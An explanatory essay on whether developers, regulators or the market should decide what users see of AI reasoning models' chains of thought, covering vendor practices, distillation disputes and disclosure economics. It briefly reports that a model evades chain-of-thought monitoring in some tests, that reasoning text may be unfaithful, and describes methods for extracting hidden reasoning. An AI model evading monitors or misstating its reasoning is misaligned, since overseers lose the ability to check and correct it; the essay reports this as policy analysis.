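# Who should decide what users see of an AI model's reasoning: developers, regulators or the market

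## What a model's reasoning is and who can see it today

Many AI language models now write a long working text before they answer. This helps them on hard problems because they can try an approach, check it and drop it before committing to an answer. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, and they call models that routinely produce it *reasoning models*. The text can be many times longer than the answer. Users seldom see it as the model wrote it, because the model's *developer*, the company that trains it and runs or releases it, decides whether to show the text, replace it with a summary or withhold it.

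Some people would let developers alone decide what users see of a model's reasoning. Others expect competition for customers to settle it, or want regulators to. Still others want a legal right to see the reasoning, both for users and for people whom an AI system helps to judge, such as loan applicants. Each position depends on facts about what the reasoning text is, where it goes and who already has it.

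### The terms, in one example

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows what customers receive with a sample problem in *Thinking*, its guide for programmers. The problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The response begins with a few lines of working that apply Euclid's algorithm: 1071 is 2 × 462 plus 147, then 462 is 3 × 147 plus 21, then 147 is 7 × 21 with nothing left over, so the divisor is 21. The answer follows, with a tidier explanation.

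The working that users see is a *reasoning summary*, a shorter text that a different model writes to describe the chain of thought. *Raw reasoning* is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it, and Anthropic shows none of it, even for simple arithmetic. According to Anthropic, a model restates the question while reasoning, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. A summary can leave out most of these steps.

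OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows a reasoning summary beside the raw text in one document, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers models whose parameters the company has published. In its sample response, the summary has a headline about calculating the volume of gold for a layer on Pluto, and the raw text opens with "The user asked me to think". The sample only illustrates a data format, but it gives some idea of the difference in register.

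*Reasoning tokens* are the units of text in the chain of thought. Customers pay for these tokens whether or not they see them. A sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The answer was therefore at most 162 tokens long, less than 14 percent of the billed output. When customers ask for a summary of the reasoning, Anthropic and Google both charge for the full reasoning, not the summary.

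All this text comes from *activations*, the numbers inside a model as it computes each token. Researchers need special tools to interpret them. The chain of thought is much easier to read, so the dispute is mostly about text. But the model writes that text, which is not a log of the computation and may omit or misstate what led to the answer. The text's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what led to the answer.

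### What happens to a request

A business that builds an assistant on a commercial model is a *deployer*, and the person typing to the assistant is the *user*. The deployer's program sends the user's question to the developer's API (application programming interface, the channel through which software sends requests to the model). It also sends settings, including one that controls how much reasoning the model does and another that controls whether the API returns a summary of that reasoning.

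The model writes its chain of thought on the developer's servers. It may write none for an easy question, and OpenAI estimates that it may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for harder ones. A customer who sets the output limit too low can pay for a long chain of thought and receive no answer, so OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

If the deployer has asked for a summary, a second model then condenses the text. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas and that the model doing the reasoning never receives them. Customers have to take the first claim on trust, because they would need the raw text to check it. OpenAI's summariser also reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. Any summary the user reads has therefore been edited under rules the developer sets.

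These summaries can also mislead because they are written in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake one for the model's own reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary has about seventy words on keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer is six words long.

The response that reaches the deployer contains the answer, a count of reasoning tokens, sometimes a summary, and often an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which only the holder of the key can read. The encrypted copy exists because these models keep no memory between requests, so each request must include the earlier conversation. When a model pauses to use a tool, for instance to look up the weather or run a program, it needs its earlier reasoning to continue. The deployer's program therefore sends the encrypted copy back unchanged,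 and the developer's server decrypts it for the model. OpenAI can also store the reasoning on its own servers, in which case the deployer sends only a reference to the previous response. Deployers who opt out of storage get the encrypted copy by default.

Developers restrict where the copy will work. OpenAI discards the reasoning if the conversation moves to a different model family, a less capable model, another organisation or another user. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also does so if someone has edited an earlier part of the conversation. It lists this among its safeguards against *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Preventing distillation is a large part of the developers' case for secrecy. Anthropic has similar rules. On its recent models, a request can fail if the deployer's program has altered an earlier message, and Claude Fable 5.2's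 reasoning works only with that model and the related Claude Mythos 5.2.

The encrypted copy is therefore a poor record for deployers. A business could archive its copies in case a customer later disputed a decision, but only the developer could open them.

A deployer who receives a summary of a model's reasoning cannot reliably get the full version by telling the model to write it out in the answer. Anthropic may refuse such a request on several recent Claude models, and it categorizes these refusals as "reasoning_extraction". It can also withhold parts of the reasoning on safety grounds, returning them only in encrypted form.

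Agents, models that work through many steps with tools, can run for a long time with nothing on the screen. Anthropic's recent models can write short notes between steps to tell the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. A deployer can display these notes and keep the reasoning hidden. The deployer receives only a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two, while the model gets the full note back on the next request.

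### What eight companies return

Current documentation for programmers describes five companies' practices as of October 2026. Google's *Gemini thinking* covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. xAI, which makes the Grok models, states that it encrypts the reasoning content itself and that customers can send it back for context. Meta's suggested set-up for its Muse Spark 1.1 model requests a summary and encrypted reasoning.

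The entries for DeepSeek, Qwen (the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba) and Mistral come from an academic paper, *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026). It compared seven providers in March 2026 as background to a tool for finding errors in reasoning. Its example for DeepSeek is R1, a model from early 2025, so these three rows are the most likely to be out of date.

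| Developer | Models | Reasoning a customer can get | What arrives if the customer asks for nothing | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and other current reasoning models | Summary, never raw text | No readable reasoning; a token count | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Summary, never raw text | An empty text field and an encrypted copy | Anthropic, October 2026 |
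| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary, never raw text | Summary and an encrypted copy | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | Summary | The answer and an encrypted signature | Google, October 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | Encrypted copy | Encrypted copy and a token count | xAI, October 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Summary and an encrypted copy | The suggested set-up requests both explicitly | Meta, October 2026 |
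| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Raw text | Raw text in its own field | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Qwen | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Raw text | Raw text in its own field | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Mistral | Magistral | Raw text | Raw text in its own field | Chen and colleagues, March 2026 |

Chen and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning through the API, but Anthropic states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought". The table follows Anthropic, which knows what its own service returns. The error probably comes from the survey's test for raw reasoning, which is whether a trace comes back in a dedicated field, such as one named "thinking". Anthropic returns a field of that name but puts a summary in it. The survey's other "raw" entries are based on the same test, but they are less likely to be wrong because DeepSeek and Qwen have published the parameters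 of the models in question, so anyone can run them and compare.

xAI's practice varies from one model to another. Box, a company that resells access to several developers' models, described the raw traces of Grok 3 Mini as accessible in Box's notes on that model, which dates from April 2025. Customers of Oracle's cloud service can get summaries from a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, as Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* explains. Through Google's cloud, by contrast, Grok models return a count of reasoning tokens and no separate reasoning text, according to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*.

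Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries of their models' reasoning in their consumer chat apps, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text.

Defaults probably matter more than the range of settings, since many programmers never change a setting they don't need to. Anthropic used to send a summary unless the customer declined it, but from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards it sends an empty field unless the customer asks for the summary. It says the main benefit of leaving the text out is that the answer starts to appear sooner. The price is the same either way. OpenAI's customers must request a summary, may first have to verify their organisation, and may still receive no text. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer listed an August 2025 response from the model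 o3 that contained twelve empty summaries. This is one complaint about a model that OpenAI has since superseded, and it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Google also warns programmers that a summary may be absent, for example when the model has done little reasoning.

### Models that anyone can run

None of these settings apply to people who run an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters the developer has published, on their own machines. They can read its raw reasoning because the reasoning is ordinary output. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, use markers to assign each passage of output to a channel, with the chain of thought in "analysis" and the answer in "final". Software then separates the two, and the person running the model can keep both. They can also record the model's activations, which the commercial services in the table do not return.

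OpenAI can withhold raw reasoning from users of its hosted models, and says it will do so for the time being. Because the parameters of gpt-oss are public, OpenAI can only recommend how others handle that model's reasoning. It intends the raw text for analysis and safety research by those who run the model, and tells them to show end users a filtered summary instead. The raw text may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the deployer meant to keep private.

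The decision then passes to whoever hosts the model. OpenAI asks hosts to follow the convention of OpenRouter, which gives programmers one interface to many companies' models. Under that convention, hosts return the raw reasoning unless the customer asks them to exclude it, the reverse of the default at the large commercial services. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, likewise returns reasoning in a field next to the answer. Some developers sell access to one model and let programmers run another themselves. Meta, for example, sells access to Muse Spark, and the pages around *Models* on its developer site explain how to obtain and run Muse Glimmer.

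### Who could read the reasoning

At a commercial service, the developer's staff and software are best placed to see a model's reasoning, because the raw text is produced on the company's servers. The software may matter more than the staff, who could not read the output of millions of requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes systems that monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its makers or users intended, and raise alerts when necessary. Such monitoring is one of the main safety uses of a chain of thought.

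As the table shows, deployers get an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they cannot read, and a summary if they ask for one and the developer offers it. The developer sets the most that anyone outside can see, and the deployer decides how much of that to show users. Anthropic suggests omitting the summary text altogether when a deployer's application does not display it. In ChatGPT and other apps run by a model's developer, the developer makes both decisions.

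*Outside evaluators*, independent bodies that test or investigate a developer's models, see no more than other customers if they use an ordinary account. To see more, they need an agreement with the developer, which the developer can refuse. Regulators, courts and other authorities normally receive nothing unless they ask, and what they can demand depends on the jurisdiction and the type of decision.

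The *affected person* is someone a system helps to make a decision about, such as a job applicant or a patient. This person has the least access to the model's reasoning and may never have used the system or known of it. The response goes to the account that sent the request. An applicant whom a model helped to reject has no account, so she learns only the outcome unless the deployer volunteers some of the reasoning or a law requires it to. The deployer itself may have only a summary, and if it kept the default settings, it may not have even that.

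### Display, retention and legibility

Today the developer decides by default what users see of a model's reasoning. It also decides more than what appears on screen, though most of the public argument is about display.

The second part is retention. If an agent deletes a company's files and the company wants to know why a month later, display settings do not help unless someone has kept the raw text. Under what OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention, OpenAI returns the reasoning to the deployer in encrypted form, so the deployer holds a copy that only OpenAI can read. Developers also choose how long a model can use its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, while GPT-5.6 uses whatever is available. Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Opus 4.5.

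Legibility is whether a reader who has the text can understand it. A developer's training choices affect how much a model writes down, how plainly it writes, and how closely the text matches what the model does. These qualities affect *monitorability*, the degree to which someone watching a model can tell what it is doing. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reported for the trade publication eWeek that OpenAI acknowledges Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought, though the company also describes it as more capable and better aligned. A law requiring OpenAI to publish all of Astra's raw reasoning would not reduce that problem.

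## The case for letting developers decide

The developers that make this decision today defend it on grounds of safety and competition. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, it withheld their raw reasoning and explained why. Willison (2024) reproduced the explanation the same day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI argued that if the chain of thought is faithful and readable, the company can monitor it for signs that, for example, the model is manipulating a user. This only works if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. The chain of thought may well break those policies as a result, and OpenAI did not want users to see that. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of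 thought monitoring".

OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted. Willison, a programmer who builds on these models, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning. He called the policy a big step backwards because customers could no longer see how the model had handled their own prompts. A commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional saw a tension in the safety reason, because OpenAI had said both that it left the chain of thought untrained to keep it honest and that building its policies into the chain of thought was a good way to teach the model values. Both statements could be true if OpenAI taught the model to reason about the rules without penalising what it wrote while reasoning.

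The safety reason also depended on the model's reasoning being "faithful and legible", a condition that may be getting harder to meet. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

Anthropic's current, shorter explanation to programmers is that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", and it does not define misuse there. Its refusal category for people who ask for the reasoning is "reasoning_extraction", which suggests that by misuse it mainly means copying. It could also mean studying the reasoning to find ways around a model's safeguards. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists that risk among the arguments against disclosure.

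The developers' case rests on four claims: rivals could use the reasoning to copy the model, the raw text may contain harmful or confidential material, readers may misunderstand it, and only the developer knows the system well enough to choose what to show. Developers have published far more about copying than about the other three.

### How distillation works

A company distils a model, called the teacher, by sending it many prompts, recording the outputs and training its own model, called the student, to produce similar ones. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said that companies now often use distillation to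 generate training data.

Much distillation is legitimate. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models for research. In an August 2026 letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) urged policymakers not to equate distillation with misappropriation. The dispute is over companies that build rival products by distilling another company's model without permission.

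Reasoning is particularly useful to a rival that trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. The answer to a hard mathematics problem gives the student model only the result, while the chain of thought also contains the steps, including the checks and abandoned attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, calls chains of thought a prime target. Its *Adversarial Distillation* describes three ways to get at them. A rival can ask for step-by-step reasoning on difficult problems and store each prompt with its reasoning and answer. It can submit a chain of thought of its own and ask the stronger model to criticise it. Or it can have the stronger model grade other models' work and explain its grading in detail. A rival can use the last two methods without seeing the model's raw reasoning.

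A student model may need very few examples. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with carefully chosen reasoning traces. They combined this with "budget forcing", which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues report that the resulting model, s1-32B, beat o1-preview by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics.

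This doesn't mean that 1,000 examples can produce a leading model, because Qwen2.5 had already been extensively trained. One explanation of such results is that a few good examples bring out abilities a model already has. The gain was also the largest reported, and it was in competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Still, the result is awkward for developers, since one account could gather 1,000 examples without attracting attention. Chen, Deng and colleagues use the same result to argue for disclosure, because disclosure helps people build small, capable models that can run on their own devices.

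### The accusations against rivals

Developers say rivals are already copying them. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this but did not describe it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*.

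Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made more specific accusations in February 2026, that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request data and other technical evidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check the underlying logs.

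| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What Anthropic says it sought | Attempts to obtain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive answers | Asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase |
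| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use, coordination of tools | None listed |

MiniMax accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic says MiniMax was after coding and tool use, which Claude reveals in its answers and actions, so hiding the reasoning would have done little to stop it. DeepSeek, which did target reasoning, accounts for about one percent.

OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Google reported "intellectual-property theft" of its systems without naming anyone, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*. The companies that Anthropic named had not replied publicly when that article appeared.

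In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the developers. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic had already named. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and listed extracting reasoning among their advanced tactics. They also said that MiniMax had distilled reasoning, which Anthropic had not claimed.

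Parts of the advisory are hard to follow. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may be including later versions of DeepSeek's models. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to run.

Toner, who testified five months before the advisory, agreed that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they keep pace with American companies. She also pointed out that a rival can use distillation to shorten or skip some stages of training but still has to do the rest. Her description is closer to how the technique works than that of Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, who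 told Mint that China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models".

China has rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* noted that many people accuse the American firms making the allegations of training on other people's work without permission. That may weaken the firms' moral claim to protection, but it does not affect whether showing raw reasoning would help rivals copy a model.

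### How much hiding protects

Hiding raw reasoning probably makes models harder to copy. Anthropic described DeepSeek asking Claude to "imagine and articulate" the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. A justification written afterwards is likely to be a poorer guide than the original reasoning, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to ask for one if it could have bought the original. Hiding reasoning also helps where developers cannot block the buyer. Tom's Hardware reported that foreign companies buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Those logs contain only what the customer received, which for most large American services means the answer and perhaps a summary.

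But the protection is incomplete. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* describes research published in 2026 showing that outsiders can extract reasoning from models whose developers withhold it. Rivals may also need the reasoning less than they did. In its February letter, quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI said that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting chains of thought and were now combining data generated by other models with large-scale cleaning and further training on which answers are better.

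Rivals can also get raw reasoning from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and gpt-oss. A developer that hides its own reasoning therefore protects only the difference in quality between that reasoning and the best that is openly available. This could be worth a great deal to a company with a clear lead, but the value shrinks as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's post gives no estimate of how much copying its summaries prevent, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the loss to users.

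### How developers enforce the decision

Terms of service are developers' basic tool against distillation. Toner testified that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard distillation to build a competing model as a breach of contract. Developers can close the accounts of customers who break the terms. In autumn 2024 Microsoft's security staff noticed accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The two companies blocked them, The Decoder reported.

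A contract does little against a company that hides its identity. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but says that Chinese companies buy it from resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI described similar evasion in a memo to Congress, which suggests that its blocking has not solved the problem.

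Developers also act against individual requests to reveal reasoning. Some early users who tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning said that OpenAI threatened to remove their access. Anthropic sometimes refuses such requests and has built software to detect attempts to extract reasoning for use as training data. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company has systems to prevent distillation. According to Semafor, OpenAI described these systems, which include machine learning and human review, in its February letter to Congress.

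These defences can catch the wrong people. Anthropic gave an example of the kind of prompt distillers send, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". An ordinary analyst might write the same thing. Anthropic says distillers reveal themselves by sending tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method it describes also has harmless uses, and Toner warned that efforts to stop distillation are likely to flag legitimate customers.

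The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, to make the data they collect less useful. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distilling would notice a refusal, but would have no way of knowing that they were paying for worse answers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without affecting legitimate customers, but outsiders cannot check how often it succeeds.

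### Harmful and confidential text

A model's reasoning may include things it would leave out of its answer. If someone asks how to make a poison, for example, the model might work through the chemistry before refusing, so the raw reasoning might be unsafe to show even though the answer is safe. The reasoning can also reveal a deployer's instructions. If a shop tells its assistant the largest discount it may offer and asks it not to mention the figure, the model could easily repeat the figure in its reasoning while working out a reply to a customer.

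OpenAI gives both reasons when it advises companies that run gpt-oss to show end users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. The company has little commercial reason to hide this reasoning, since any competitor can download the model and generate it. The advice therefore suggests that OpenAI's concern about harmful and confidential text is sincere.

However, the advice covers only end users. OpenAI trusts companies that run gpt-oss, and customers of companies that host it, to read the raw text and filter it before their own users see it. A business that pays for GPT-6.2 Astra through the API gets only a summary, although it could filter the text in the same way. Confidentiality does not explain the difference either, because the business wrote the instructions that the reasoning might reveal.

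OpenAI could reply that its hosted models are more capable, so their raw reasoning might contain more dangerous material. That is plausible for subjects such as biology and chemistry, where OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's capabilities at its "High" threshold. The concern hardly applies to a spreadsheet formula or a customer's complaint about a late parcel, and the company could withhold dangerous passages and show the rest.

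### Misled readers and the developer's knowledge

Some defenders of hiding raw reasoning argue that it would mislead readers, since many could not spot a flawed step and might trust a wrong answer more after seeing the working. Chen, Deng and colleagues add that models sometimes switch between languages in the middle of their reasoning, or plan at length without making progress. This may be part of what OpenAI meant by "user experience". These are good reasons to keep the raw text out of the main window, but weaker reasons to refuse it to a customer who asks.

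Developers also claim to be the only ones who know enough to decide. They see the attacks on their services, and they can compare the raw text with the summaries. They know how each new model writes, and models change every few months. Brockman acknowledged that the public has a reasonable interest in distillation but called solving it "ultimately" a technical question. A regulator that set one rule for all models could easily get it wrong, or the rule could be out of date within a year.

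This argument is strong on technical questions, such as how to detect distillers or which passages are dangerous. It is less convincing on how much risk of copying a developer should accept so that, for example, a business can investigate a mistake by its AI agent. That choice affects people with different interests, including the developer. Much of the developer's advantage in knowledge also comes from its own secrecy. Toner told the Senate that companies share information about AI progress at their own discretion, in the format they find most convenient. Developers could share more with outsiders who know too little to decide.

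Toner opposed forcing companies to disclose anything that would damage their competitiveness, and she counted training data as sensitive. Raw reasoning arguably is too, because a rival can train on it, and she did not call for developers to publish it. But she also said that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks, and that disclosing most of what the public needs, such as safety test results, would do little commercial harm if done appropriately.

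### Safety and commercial motives

The main difficulty for outsiders is that developers have both safety and commercial reasons to hide a model's reasoning. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* describes both incentives for o1. A company that cared only about safety might withhold the raw text because it feared that pressure to clean up the text would make it less useful for monitoring. A company that cared only about profit might withhold it to keep competitors from copying the model. Both companies would publish the same summaries and could give the same explanation.

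We can distinguish developers' safety motive from their fear of copying only in particular cases. In the advice on gpt-oss, the safety reason seems to be real. Deployers who pay for hosted models could filter harmful text themselves, so fear of copying is the more likely reason for giving them only summaries. Access for outside evaluators would be another test. An evaluator who reads raw reasoning on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement poses little risk of copying and could help with safety, so a developer that put safety first should be willing to grant access.

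Developers can reply that OpenAI disclosed its commercial motive, naming competitive advantage in the same sentence as monitoring. They can also argue that copying is itself a safety problem. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both warn that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. A developer that shows too little reasoning can show more later, but it cannot take back text that rivals have already trained on.

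The point about safeguards is reasonable but limited, because a company that trains a powerful model without distillation may also leave the safeguards out. Distillation only makes the process faster, and nobody outside the companies involved can say how much of that speed comes from training on the model's reasoning rather than on its ordinary answers.

Together, the developers' arguments make a good case against giving everyone the raw reasoning of the most capable models. They are much weaker grounds for refusing it to, for example, a hospital that has agreed not to train models on the text and wants to investigate a single disputed case.

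## The case for letting the market decide

The argument for letting the market decide is that customers who value visible reasoning will pay more for it or switch suppliers to get it, and developers who want their business will show it. A hospital that cannot get raw reasoning from one developer, for example, can look for another that will supply it. Customers who never read the reasoning can buy a model that hides it. A games studio, a law firm and a hospital can each choose for themselves, so no official has to work out what the reasoning is worth to them.

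The market argument accounts for developers' fear of distillation. If a developer would lose more from copying than its customers would pay to read the reasoning, both sides are better off when the developer hides it.

One objection is that customers cannot judge what a developer keeps from them. Economists answer that buyers can learn a good deal from a seller's silence.

### The unravelling result

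In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows the quality of its product when buyers do not. They argued that if the seller can prove that quality at no cost, it will do so without any law requiring it, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Dranove and Jin call this the unravelling result in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

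Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, one at each level. Buyers know the range but not which seller has which quality. If a seller proves its quality, buyers pay a price equal to it. They pay each silent seller the average quality of all the silent ones. Before anyone discloses, every seller gets 5.5.

| Round | Silent sellers | What each silent seller gets | Who gains by disclosing |
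|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Each time the better sellers disclose, the average quality of the silent group falls, and the next-best sellers want to disclose too. Seller 1 gets 1 either way. Buyers end up knowing the quality of all ten products, even if seller 1 stays silent.

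Now suppose that disclosure costs 2. Seller 8 would keep 6 after paying, which beats 5.5, so sellers 8, 9 and 10 disclose. The other seven average 4, so seller 7 discloses and keeps 5. That lowers the average to 3.5, so seller 6 discloses and keeps 4. The remaining five get 3 each. Seller 5 would also keep 3 if it disclosed, so it is indifferent, and the four below it stay silent.

If disclosure costs 5, no seller discloses. Even seller 10, which has the best product, would keep only 5 by disclosing, but gets 5.5 by staying silent. In general, the best of the silent sellers discloses only if its quality is more than one plus twice the cost, so any cost above 4.5 keeps every seller silent.

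This kind of silence doesn't necessarily need a law to fix it. Buyers in the example pay 55 in total whether everyone discloses or no one does. A law that forced all ten sellers to disclose at a cost of 5 each would use up 50 just to move money from the worse sellers to the better ones. Dranove and Jin credit Boyan Jovanovic with showing in 1982 that mandatory disclosure is excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. The calculation changes if buyers use the information to find products that suit them better, or if sellers improve because buyers are watching.

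### What the result assumes

Above all, buyers must be able to verify what a seller discloses. If they can't, a seller whose quality is 1 out of 10 can claim to be a 10. Buyers then learn to ignore such claims and go back to assuming that every seller is average, at 5.5.

Dranove and Jin list several more conditions. Quality must vary along a single scale, and sellers must know exactly where their products fall on it. Disclosure must be free, and sellers must not adjust theirs in response to their rivals'. Buyers must all want the same thing and be willing to pay something for every improvement. They must also know what range of quality is on offer and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

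Hosted AI models fail the first test because customers cannot check a reasoning summary or tell whether someone has edited what a developer calls raw text. People who run an open-weight model can verify its reasoning because they can generate it themselves.

The single scale also fits AI models poorly. Reasoning text is one feature of a model, and customers can test others, for example by trying the model on some contracts to see how well it reviews them. If it does well, they have little reason to assume the worst when the developer hides its reasoning.

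### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

Economists have tested unravelling on much simpler products. Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect, American food companies could usually choose whether to print a nutrition label. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) compared labels and supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change. Before it, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. This part of the evidence fits the theory.

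But the process stopped partway. The dressings without labels varied widely in fat, and the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once the law required a label. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the new labels would have given them no reason to buy less. The makers of the fattiest dressings were in the same position as seller 1 in the example with a cost of 2, who gets 3 by hiding among better sellers. Labels are cheap and fat content is easy to check, so voluntary disclosure was about as likely to work here as it is anywhere.

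Restaurant hygiene is a more disputed case. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants for years, but customers did not see the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to put grade cards in restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the cards came in. They reported three effects:

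- Inspection scores rose by about five percent.
- Revenue, which had not responded to hygiene at all, became about five percent higher at a restaurant with an A than at one with a B.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

The famous finding that Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent probably does not hold. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the result, then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer data showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so illness was already falling. The original method also gave almost the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades.

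In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the finding of a decline relative to the rest of California but conceded that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that an outbreak was ending across the region.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so their work does not challenge the finding that customers responded to the grades. The rise in scores is less secure than it looks, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to rule out more lenient inspections as the cause.

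Los Angeles also offers some evidence for voluntary disclosure. Cities within the county could adopt the rule when they chose, and until they did, restaurants received a grade card but didn't have to display it. Hygiene scores improved almost as much in those cities as where display was compulsory. So a public body may be able to supply a trustworthy grade in a standard format and let sellers decide whether to show it. Jin and Leslie cautioned that owners may have been expecting display to become compulsory soon.

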